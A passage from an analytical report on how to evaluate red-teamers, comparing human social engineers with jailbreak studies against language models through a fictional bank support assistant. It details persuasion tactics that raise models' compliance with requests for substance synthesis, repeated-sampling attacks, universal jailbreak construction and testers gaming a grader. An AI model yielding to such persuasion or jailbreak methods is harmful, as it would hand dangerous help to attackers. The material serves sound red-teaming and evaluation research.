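The evidence from telephone calls is much thinner. In 2024, DEF CON staged a match between AI callers and two experienced social engineers who also organised the vishing contest. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, reports that the AI reached 17 objectives in 22 minutes and the humans reached 12. The AI would have won on a count of objectives, but the humans won on points, 1,500 to 1,450, because their pretext got them to the more valuable objectives early.

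Carpenter helped build the AI callers and published his account on the blog of KnowBe4, which sells security training. McKay independently reports that the humans won narrowly. Carpenter also says that the people who answered did not realise they were talking to a machine. But according to McKay, the organisers do not contact employees after the contest, so nobody seems to have asked them. One match against one pair of people is too little evidence to rank AI and human callers.

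A contest for AI callers followed in 2025. DirectDefense, the winning firm, says in *Hacking the Human Voice* that the judges considered technical innovation and creativity as well as objectives reached, and that its system replied in under 0.8 seconds. Wintermeyer, however, saw delays of several seconds, a bot that insulted someone and others that kept repeating a question. One bot persuaded an employee to open a web page chosen by the jury. In a real attack, such a page could have installed malware.

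None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the sender, because the human and AI attackers also chose different words or pretexts. To measure only a caller's skill on the phone, the bank would have to give several callers the same pretext and assign employees to them at random. To also measure skill at choosing a pretext, it would let each caller develop one from the same information.

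### Employees, procedures or testers?

Testing firms and their critics disagree about what a social-engineering test should measure. Social-Engineer's *2024 State of Vishing Report* (2024) advertises metrics on "the behavior of your targeted staff". Companies have some reason to want these metrics, given the evidence on repeat clickers, because they could give those employees extra protection. But a single test is a poor way to find them. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, 69% of the employees who clicked at least once in a series of eight emails never clicked again.

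Other testers want to measure procedures. NetSPI, which sells such tests, describes the goal in *I'm Just Asking Questions* as finding weaknesses in policy and training, with no "gotcha" moment for the employee. *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment* gives a practical reason for this. A determined tester almost always gets sensitive information from somebody, but the organisation's controls affect how useful that information is and how hard it is to get. If so, the bank learns little from hearing that the tester succeeded. It needs to know whether the help desk called the employee back before resetting a password, and what the tester could do with the password afterwards.

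A click rate alone can mean little to a client. In IBM's *Social Engineering Training*, an IBM tester recalls that the security chief of a very large company replied "So what?" after hearing that almost 60% of its employees had clicked a malicious link.

*Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* argues for dropping these attacks because they are risky, often involve inappropriate behaviour and rarely produce useful results. It recommends simulating the compromise that such an attack would cause, then testing whether the defenders detect and respond to it. This spares the employees and tests the defenders more clearly. But if the bank gives its testers a login to stand in for a stolen one, it won't discover that its help desk gives new passwords to anyone who sounds stressed.

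Scores can also describe the testers. Hackfest's rules state that the contest focuses on the contestants' skills. A practitioner's manual, O'Reilly's *Detection, Measurement, and Reporting*, advises testers to calculate their own success rates, but adds that helping a client often means making themselves detectable. These two pieces of advice conflict if the client judges testers by their success rates, because a tester who deliberately becomes easier to catch, so that employees can practise, will look less skilled.

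In his interview study, Steinmetz treats the measurement of outcomes separately from the use of tests in security-awareness programmes. A bank running an awareness programme might want every employee to get the same moderately difficult email, so that it can compare departments or track progress. If it were assessing its procedures instead, it might let the tester adapt to each employee and keep trying until a control stops the attack. The adaptive test would probably produce more disclosures, even with the same tester and staff.

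Interviews can show what practitioners count as success, but not whether that success reflects a tester's skill or an easy target. *Towards a Social Engineering Test Framework* noted that the literature seldom addressed how to measure social engineering.

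## Carrying a success rate over from people to a model

The tester who got 18 of 60 bank employees to name their security software can't use that 30% disclosure rate to predict how often attacks on the bank's support assistant would succeed. The bank therefore can't simply hire its best callers to test the assistant. The tester asked each employee one question once, whereas an attack on a model usually consists of many tries at a single system. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against a similar mistake in medicine, judging a new treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

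The phone results might still help the bank choose testers if people who are good at persuading employees are also good at persuading models. The evidence for that is indirect and comes mostly from experiments with prewritten messages.

### How a model differs from an employee

An employee who becomes suspicious of a caller remembers the call, but a model that refuses a tester has no record of the refusal in a new conversation unless the application stores earlier ones. The tester can then change a few words or resend the same message. Applications usually choose each token partly at random, so even an identical message may get a different answer.

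A tester can send a model the same request 100 times, which a caller could hardly do with one employee. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, with no jailbreak and with the randomness at a common default setting. The same plain requests had a success rate of 0% in the main part of their study. After 100 tries, half of them had produced at least one answer that an AI judge counted as a success, although some of the model's replies were incoherent or off the subject.

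Employees also warn each other, sometimes within minutes. A model alerts nobody unless the bank adds an alarm, for example by logging refusals and blocking an account after ten of them. A test that bypasses such limits will overstate what one customer could do through the chat window, though perhaps not what a patient attacker with many accounts could do.

Good callers listen for hesitation or a drop in someone's voice and adjust what they say next, but a chat window gives them only text. However, some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the bank may be able to show this to its testers. In one experiment, a model's reasoning included the remark that the user was trying to win it over with flattery, which employees rarely tell a caller.

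A success rate across employees also has different consequences from a success rate across tries at one assistant. If a caller fools one employee in twenty, the other nineteen may be safe from that approach. But the bank has only one assistant, so anyone who learns a message that gets past it once in twenty tries can keep sending that message until the bank changes something.

### Twenty tries at 5%

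If each try at a scenario has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

This assumes that every scenario is equally hard. If half of the bank's scenarios are immune, perhaps because the payment software enforces the limit, and each try at the other half succeeds 10% of the time, the average success rate per try is still 5%. After 20 tries at each scenario, the tester can expect to have broken 88% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 44% of all scenarios. More tries cannot raise that second figure above 50%.

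If each try breaks scenario *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected share of scenarios broken within *n* tries is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ across the scenarios. For a given average probability, this share is highest when all the scenarios are equally hard, so putting the average into the formula overestimates the share if some scenarios are harder than others.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by assuming that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expected share broken within *n* tries is then

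1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *n*)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *n*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, the average probability is again 5%, but most scenarios are harder than average and a few are much easier. The three cases compare as follows:

| Tries at each scenario | All yield at 5% | Half immune, half yield at 10% | Beta distribution averaging 5% |
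|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 71% |

The last two columns match at 1 try and at 20 but are far apart at 100. A persistent attacker can never break more than half of the scenarios in the half-immune case, but will eventually break nearly all of them in the beta case. A bank that stopped at 20 tries and recorded only the overall percentage could not tell which case it was in, so it should also record the number of successes in each scenario.

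Real tests also show that success over repeated tries depends on how much the chance of success varies between prompts. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of a model's output, the average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the chance of success varied much more from prompt to prompt.

Tries may not be independent either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-copies of one message, randomly varied messages and messages adapted to earlier refusals will produce different curves. It recommends fixing the number of tries beforehand and reporting the results at several points, because a tester who chooses the stopping point afterwards can choose one that makes the results look better.

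Unequal numbers of tries can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that wraps a request in layers of fiction with one that repeatedly rephrases it. On Vicuna, another old model, rephrasing led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and the fiction method got one. When each could produce five, rephrasing trailed by 50 points. The rephrasing method also ran fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the extra answers may not explain the whole reversal. Two human testers could be misranked in the same way if one had more tries than the other.

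Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound answers, 100 tries at a scenario in which the model never fails have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Weak judges can have much higher error rates. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little online text, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while an AI judge counted 2.7%. The researchers checked 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

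*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if every try works. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing a test of 20 tries. This rule measures reliability, which matters to an attacker who can send the bank only one email. For an attacker who can keep trying in the chat window all night, the chance of at least one success matters more.

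### Seven principles of persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini described seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026), he and six co-authors tested whether these principles also work on models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, for help with making regulated substances.

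For each principle, the researchers wrote one message that used it and a control message of similar length, tone and context that did not. In the authority test, for example, the request came from a famous scientist in one version and a stranger in the other. They ran every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

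| Principle | Why people comply | Control | With the principle | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | They defer to experts and officials | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | They try to act consistently with what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | They cooperate with people they like, including people who praise them | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | They feel obliged to return a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |
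| Scarcity | They value something more when supply or time is short | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | They judge what is appropriate by what similar people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | They favour people who share an identity with them, such as relatives | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Some individual effects were much larger. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with one steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when the message said that the model's sister was asking.

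An AI judge rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance. Partial compliance meant the model named the chemicals but left out details such as quantities or temperatures. The headline rates appear to count both partial and full compliance, since Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the models complied to some extent in 35.3% of control conversations. Human raters checked 70 conversations, and their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.73, which is reasonable agreement but leaves room for error in the individual rates.

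The researchers don't know exactly why the principles work. Their best guess is that models learn from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and help their relatives. Developers then train the models further on ratings from people, who tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers.

The matched controls make this much better evidence than a tester's report that flattery worked. The results show that small changes in the social setting of a request can change how often a model complies, and they suggest that a tester who knows persuasion well would have useful ideas to try.

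### The earlier study and the importance of wording

The same group had found a larger effect on an older model. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, across 28,000 conversations, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0% according to the original preprint, or from 33.4% to 72.1% according to the group's later account.

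The rise was therefore about 39 points in the first study and 16 in the second. The researchers suggest that reasoning models are more resistant, and note that the earlier request for an insult was easier. But the messages and the scoring also changed, so the two figures do not measure how much models have improved. In a pilot, GPT-4o, an older and larger model without the reasoning step, showed a smaller rise than the newer reasoning models. Its rise was about 10 points, even after the researchers excluded conversations in which it almost always refused or almost always complied.

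The control messages in the first study may be more instructive than the headline result. All seven lidocaine controls asked the same question and were supposed to leave out or neutralise the persuasion principle. The model complied with the plainest version 0.7% of the time and with a version that added friendly conversation 99.9% of the time, so wording unrelated to the principle under test raised compliance by about 99 percentage points. The friendly version was the control for liking, and it praised humanity instead of the model. Praising the model could hardly raise the rate further, and liking had no measurable effect on the lidocaine request.

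A tester who happened to use the friendly version would have concluded that GPT-4o mini gives out the recipe freely, while one who asked bluntly would have found that it almost always refuses. The difference in their results would not necessarily mean that either tester was more persuasive with people.

The number of conversations also makes the results seem to apply more widely than they do. Running the same messages thousands of times produces a precise rate for those messages. But the 2026 experiment had only one pair of messages for each principle, adapted to six substances, and another writer's version of the same principle might do better or fail completely. The researchers warn that their results do not rank the principles.

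The researchers also had to adjust their messages for the newer models. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when these models detect a persuasion tactic. So the researchers created time pressure by hiding a countdown to a scheduled reboot in a long list of dull information. They also found that a survey in which people favoured an action made a model more likely to take it, while a survey of AIs had no effect.

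This complicates the group's claim that the tactics "require no special expertise to deploy". An ordinary user could copy a message that works, but the researchers found theirs by noticing that the obvious approach had failed and trying something subtler. Less patient testers might have stopped at the obvious approach and reported that time pressure makes models safer.

### Why the bank cannot borrow the 16 points

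The researchers tried requests about many regulated substances in a pilot, grouped the substances by type, and picked one from each group that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. This was sensible, because nobody can measure a rise in compliance if the model already complies every time, and a request that it always refuses may show no effect either. But 35.3% is therefore not the normal rate at which these models help with dangerous chemistry, and the 16-point rise applies only to borderline requests.

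If the bank's assistant gives unauthorised refunds in 2% of attempts without persuasion, the experiment gives no reason to expect a rate of 18% with persuasion. The assistant has a system prompt, filters and tools that the experiment did not include, and asking for a refund is very different from asking for a chemical synthesis. The experiment also used only English messages.

The result for commitment needs particular caution. The researchers first asked the model for a related but easier synthesis, which it provided, and then asked for the target substance. In the control, they asked only for the target substance. The two versions therefore differed in the number of turns and the amount of chemistry already in the conversation, as well as in whether the model had agreed to anything.

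The earlier answer may have worked as an example for the model to continue rather than as a commitment. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that places 20 made-up questions with harmful answers before the real request. On Vicuna, it raised the success rate from 24% to 44%, although the model had not agreed to anything beforehand. It had almost no effect on the other two models, so this only hints that examples alone might explain the result. A fairer control would first ask the model an unrelated harmless question and let it answer.

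If we leave out commitment, average compliance across the other six principles rises from about 34% to 46%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The general finding still holds, but commitment, the tactic with the largest effect, also has the least certain explanation. That may not matter much for the bank's purposes, since a tester should still try leading up to a forbidden request through permitted ones, whether or not the model's response has anything to do with consistency.

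### Tactics on the telephone

Social engineers already use most of these principles on people. Jones, Armstrong and colleagues, in *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, collected 86 real vishing attacks from articles and videos. They looked for five broader principles, which merge several of Cialdini's with ideas from research on scams:

| Principle or group | Share of the 86 attacks |
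|---|---|
| Authority | 95.3% |
| Social proof | 90.7% |
| Distraction, including time pressure | 89.5% |
| Liking, similarity and deception | 75.6% |
| Commitment, reciprocation and consistency | 25.6% |

Authority appeared in almost every call but raised the models' compliance by only 10 points. Commitment and the related tactics appeared in about a quarter of calls, yet commitment produced the biggest rise in the experiment. A caller who used the same tactics on a model as on the phone might therefore rely too much on a job title and too little on a series of small requests.

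This comparison is rough because Jones and colleagues counted how often attackers used each tactic and did not measure whether it worked. They suggest that a favour from an unknown caller would seem strange, which could explain why reciprocation is rare on the telephone even if it works elsewhere. Their sample also includes only calls that somebody chose to publish or describe. They counted a principle as present if a call matched any one of several questions about it, which helps to explain the high percentages.

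The labels do not match perfectly either. Most of the calls that Jones and colleagues coded as social proof stressed the benefits of complying, while in the model experiment, social proof meant saying that other people commonly did the same thing.

The details of the calls may be more useful than the percentages. Callers usually said they came from a reputable institution and had permission to see the information, and they rarely claimed authority over the victim. They also tended to say the information was urgent, without claiming to be in a hurry themselves. Meincke and Shapiro ended up with a similarly indirect form of time pressure when the obvious one failed on newer models. Experienced callers may be good at finding such indirect approaches, which would be a more useful skill than knowing the list of principles.

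Real callers also combine tactics, whereas the model experiments tested one principle at a time. Nearly half of the attacks used authority, distraction, social proof and the liking group together. A combination might work better on a model than any single principle, or it might make the manipulation more obvious and lead to a refusal.

### Different models respond to different tactics

A tactic that works on one model may not work on another. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also tested Cialdini's principles. Scarcity had the most influence overall and reciprocity the least, but the order varied between models. Authority ranked last on Llama 3 but high on Gemma and Phi-4, while DeepSeek was most susceptible to unity. A tester who succeeded on Gemma by impersonating experts could therefore look much less skilled on Llama 3.

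Success rates also differ between languages. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 18.1% of cases in Chinese and 43.1% in English. Attacks on MiniMax-2.7 succeeded more often in Chinese (58.1%) than in English (39.4%). Across the models, the success rate in workplace scenarios was 31.7% in Chinese and 65.0% in English. The two sets of tasks may have differed in more than language, but a bank that serves customers in several languages should not assume that a result in one applies to the others.

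### Do good social engineers make good model testers?

Some indirect evidence comes from models that attack other models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared attacking models' success rates with their scores on academic tests. Success correlated more strongly with social science scores than with science and engineering scores. The researchers speculate that good attackers may rely on psychological insight, as human social engineers do. However, more capable models score higher on nearly everything, and a multiple-choice psychology exam doesn't measure persuasion.

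No known study has compared how well professional social engineers and other people attack models. Studies of human testers may not record experience of social engineering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large test of Anthropic's safeguards. Applicants stated how much experience they had of jailbreaking models, with options ranging from newcomers to full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting security flaws. Someone who had spent ten years persuading employees to reveal their passwords, but had never attacked a model, would have counted as a newcomer.

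Meincke and colleagues did not test this either, because they compared messages, not the people who might write them. A direct test would have the same people phone employees and attack a model, with a fixed number of tries at each and no ready-made messages. If the best callers also did best against the model, the bank would have a reason to recruit testers from vishing contests. For now, a high score on the telephone is a reason to give someone a trial on the assistant, but it does not make that person's failure to break the assistant evidence that it is secure.

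## How beginners and experienced testers compare

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, ran an early experiment on how much experience attacking models helps testers. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They counted the 46 who chose 5 or lower as novices and the 46 who chose 6 or higher as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and the other half had to work without AI help, making four groups of 23.

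Every participant tried to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used model, to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could make as many or as few attempts as they liked. Raters then scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

### What the novices and experts did

The best replies the experts got scored 2 or 3 more often than the novices' did, and some novices got only refusals. The experts' total scores across all attempts were also generally higher. Yu and colleagues show these differences in charts, without a significance test. The total is a poor measure of skill, because someone who enjoyed the task and kept going could collect more points than someone who succeeded at once and left. Even a person's best score tends to rise with the number of tries.

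Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing in the plain request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The model refused every time. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. The experts who skipped this stage probably did so because they knew what the model would refuse. The novices used only a few messages on these attempts.

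Experts mostly imitated jailbreaks already circulating online, often reusing their stock phrases and the names of their fictional AI characters. Novices came up with similar strategies on their own, and their wording and content were more varied. Some presented the fake story as a way to keep people safe, an approach the researchers had not identified in the 448 jailbreaks they collected from the internet. Everyone who tried it got a detailed answer at least once.

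AI help made no significant difference to people's best scores. Yu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.116, against a threshold of 0.1. Their *t* statistic of −1.44 implies a two-sided p-value of about 0.15, which is also not significant. But with 46 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a small benefit. Nine participants used the help badly by asking ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, which it refused to do. Others had more success asking for one part, such as a cover story.

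The labels "novice" and "expert" are too strong for this experiment. Participants who rated their own knowledge 5 counted as novices, and those who chose 6 counted as experts. Few rated themselves 8 or above, and many of the "experts" may have been hobbyists who had read about jailbreaks on forums, so the experiment provides very little evidence about professionals. Yu and colleagues argue that the groups behaved so differently that the ratings must have reflected a real difference, which seems fair. If some people misjudged their own knowledge, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

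The age of the target matters more. The experts' main advantage was familiarity with public jailbreaks, which may no longer help much. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies block the ones that circulate widely. Understanding why a jailbreak worked should stay useful for longer. Models also change quickly. OpenAI reports that, in its own hacking-related jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only a few months older.

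### Three possible advantages

Experience could help a tester find more faults, find them faster, or find different ones. Suppose a beginner and an experienced tester try the same 20 scenarios. The experienced tester might make the application fail in nine and the beginner in four. Or both might succeed in the same six, but the experienced tester might take a day and the beginner a week. Or each might succeed in six, but mostly different ones.

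A deadline can make a slow tester look incapable. If the experienced tester needs an hour for each success and the beginner needs three, then after nine hours the experienced tester will have nine successes and the beginner will have three. Given 27 hours, the beginner would also reach nine. To tell whether a tester is slow or incapable, the bank would need to know when each success came and which scenario it involved.

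### More successes

Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found that an expert's jailbreaks worked much better than randomly generated ones. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as personas, encodings and false claims of authority, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand. In July 2026, they tested both sets on leading models from four companies.

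They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject instead of on a single request. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosive threats, and hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built combinations |
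|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's set was half the size of the random set, so comparing the counts understates the expert's advantage. An expert-built combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

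Much of the expert's skill was in knowing which building blocks to leave out. Timm and colleagues used the random combinations to estimate how much each block raised or lowered the success rate. The five that the expert favoured most strongly all raised it, while five that the expert avoided lowered it or made almost no difference.

This still does not compare an expert with a beginner. A beginner would notice that some random combinations make little sense, and would probably do better than chance. A beginner with the same toolkit could also make up for poor judgement by running more attacks, since Timm and colleagues estimate that random search costs about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only one expert took part, and another might have done much better or worse. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the test could not measure skill at reading a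 model's reply and adapting to it.

The zeros for the other two models show how much a comparison of testers depends on the target. If Timm and colleagues had tested only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert would have looked no better than chance. A bank comparing candidates should test them on a system that some attacks can beat and others can't, just as the persuasion researchers chose borderline requests.

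*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which a largely experienced group also failed to achieve its main goal, a universal jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had added filters that checked both the user's messages and the model's answers, and it offered up to $15,000 for such a jailbreak.

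Anthropic received 800 applications and used another of its models, Claude 3 Opus, to grade the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. It invited 405 people, most of whom had attacked models before, including a fair number of full-time bug-bounty hunters. About 183 actively took part. The company estimates, partly from the testers' own reports, that they spent 4,720 hours on the task, or about 26 hours each.

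None of the testers' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports met that threshold on more than six questions. When Anthropic required the same level of detail as the unprotected model, the most successful tester succeeded on six questions across all their reports combined. However, the filters were unusually strict and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.

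Anthropic's charts show the results by report, tester and question, but not by level of experience. A comparison by experience would be hard to interpret anyway, because newcomers had to submit a strong application to get in and so may have had more aptitude than most beginners. The test shows that many experienced people could not do what Anthropic asked in the time they spent, but it does not show whether ordinary beginners would have done worse.

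### Faster successes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published figures on expert time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

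On the first system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, but on the second, the expert had to develop a new method. The institute expects that a novice would take "far longer" to do the same, which is plausible, but it did not time any novices. A beginner who could search the internet might have been nearly as fast as the expert on the first system but far slower on the second.

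If beginners are much slower, a short test by one of them is weak evidence of security. If an experienced tester needs seven hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and has the same chance of success in each hour, the chance of finding one within *h* hours is 1 − e^(−*h*/7), which is 68% for an eight-hour day. If a beginner needs 35 hours on average, the chance in the same day is only 20%. The 35 hours is an invented figure, and a beginner who learns from each failure would not have a constant chance of success. But in this example, the beginner would probably find no universal jailbreak in a system that the experienced tester would probably have broken.

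More recent figures are still in hours. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), the institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* appears to describe the same work, and reports that the jailbreak succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The security company Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

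These times don't form a trend, because the subjects and models differ. The subject alone can make a large difference. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The same team did the testing, so the gap presumably reflects where the company had concentrated its defences. The bank can therefore infer almost nothing about how long its refund rules would hold out from an expert's seven hours on a biological jailbreak.

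How much an expert can do in an hour also depends on their access and tools. OpenAI says it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitored for misuse. It also switched off some defences so the team could examine others separately. The team combined red-teaming experience with knowledge of biosecurity, but equally skilled outsiders with only a chat window might need much longer. The Star also describes the red team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed model, so an expert's hour may include a great deal of automated work.

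An older study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), had experienced testers attack four defended versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, using only a chat window. Most of the testers, who worked for the company Scale AI, had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. Up to three testers in turn tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each tester had 30 minutes per request and did not know what the others had done.

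Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The defence with the longest average time was not the hardest to break. Testers beat it on 75.4% of requests, but they beat another, which took 13.9 minutes on average, on only 51.7%. One explanation is that the averages include only successes. A request that would have taken two hours counted as a failure, so it did not raise the average. A bank that compares testers by their minutes per success could similarly mistake a tester who gives up on every difficult scenario for a fast one.

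### Different faults

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the same requests. These attacks relied on a single message, while the testers could hold a conversation and, for example, get a harmless answer first and then ask the model to change it. The comparison below counts the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Broken by experienced testers | Broken by at least one of six programs |
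|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% |

On the fourth defence, Cygnet, testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but in a different set-up. Testers found Cygnet easier to break than RR, although it looked stronger in the automated results. Some kinds of request, such as those involving harassment or bullying, were also harder for automated attacks than for people.

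The testers therefore found weaknesses that the single-message attacks had missed, but it is less clear that they needed experience to do so. Li and colleagues had no group of beginners for comparison, and beginners can also hold a conversation. The testers also had up to three independent chances at a request, and the researchers advise caution in comparing people with programs. The result is good evidence for testing whole conversations but much weaker evidence for paying for experienced testers.

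Timm and colleagues found that expertise made attacks stronger without revealing new weak points. They ranked ten combinations of model and subject by how often attacks succeeded, once for the random set and once for the expert's set. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, the expert's jailbreaks more often worked in three or more subjects.

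But the design gave the expert little chance to find anything new. Both sets used the same 67 building blocks, and the expert had to spread the attacks evenly across 23 basic strategies. A tester who could invent strategies or adapt to the model's responses might have found faults that no random combination could expose. A ranking of subjects also would not show when two attacks succeed in the same subject by exploiting different faults.

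Beginners may notice faults that experts overlook. Yu and colleagues' novices used more varied wording than the experts, whose experience may have steered them towards jailbreaks they already knew. The researchers did not count how many distinct successful methods each group found, so the extra variety may not have uncovered more faults. A clearer example is that most of the experts never tried the plain request, without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 refused that request every time, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that some systems answer certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Those experts would have missed such a fault. The bank can avoid this by having every tester try the plain request first, even if it seems unlikely to work.

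Skilled testers may also put their effort into beating the grader. Anthropic's automated grader gave points for information that an unprotected model would typically include in its answer. In the most successful reports, testers relied largely on rewording the questions until they seemed harmless, or on getting very long answers that collected points through volume. Anthropic considered many of the resulting answers much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. One report, however, exposed a technical fault that let the system send the tester up to 128 more tokens of an answer after a filter had flagged it as harmful.

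Experience attacking models did not make up for a lack of domain knowledge. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked the testers to recover dangerous biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. Few had studied a relevant science, and the testers struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit. The researchers removed the limit and stopped the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work.

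The testers succeeded on 22 of the 43 questions (51.2%). Their successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average, but the whole effort averaged about 11 hours per question answered. The six programs together succeeded on 25.6%, so the testers' experience may still have helped. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need knowledge of the subject to recover very technical information, but they did not test anyone with that knowledge.

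### Who was compared with whom

| Study | Comparison | More successes | Faster successes | Different faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Self-rated novices and experts | Measured, and experts scored higher | No result reported | Compared tactics and wording, but not the number of distinct faults |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | One mostly experienced group against one system | Measured for the whole group | Estimated total hours only | Described successful methods for the whole group |
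| Timm and colleagues | One expert's combinations and random ones | Measured, with a large advantage on two of four models | Estimated the cost of random search, but not the expert's time | Compared success by subject, and found the same weak points |
| UK AI Security Institute | The same team against different systems | Experts succeeded every time | Timed experts, but not novices | Not measured |
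| Li and colleagues | Experienced testers and automated attacks | Measured, and testers did better | Timed the testers' successes | Found differences between people and programs |

Only Yu and colleagues compared beginners with more experienced people, and they used a model that is now several generations old. All five studies also concern jailbreaks. A tester who has spent years getting models to answer forbidden questions may have a real advantage in getting the bank's assistant to write a scam message, but may not know how to hide instructions in an email or get around the refund limit.

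## Where persuasion and technical skill find different faults

Suppose the bank hires two testers to attack its support assistant. One has spent years making voice-phishing calls, and the other tests web applications. Each gets a week with an identical copy of the assistant and the same list of goals, and they do not share findings. The bank and the assistant's faults are fictional, but most of the faults resemble ones researchers have found in simulated agents.

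### Two tests of the same assistant

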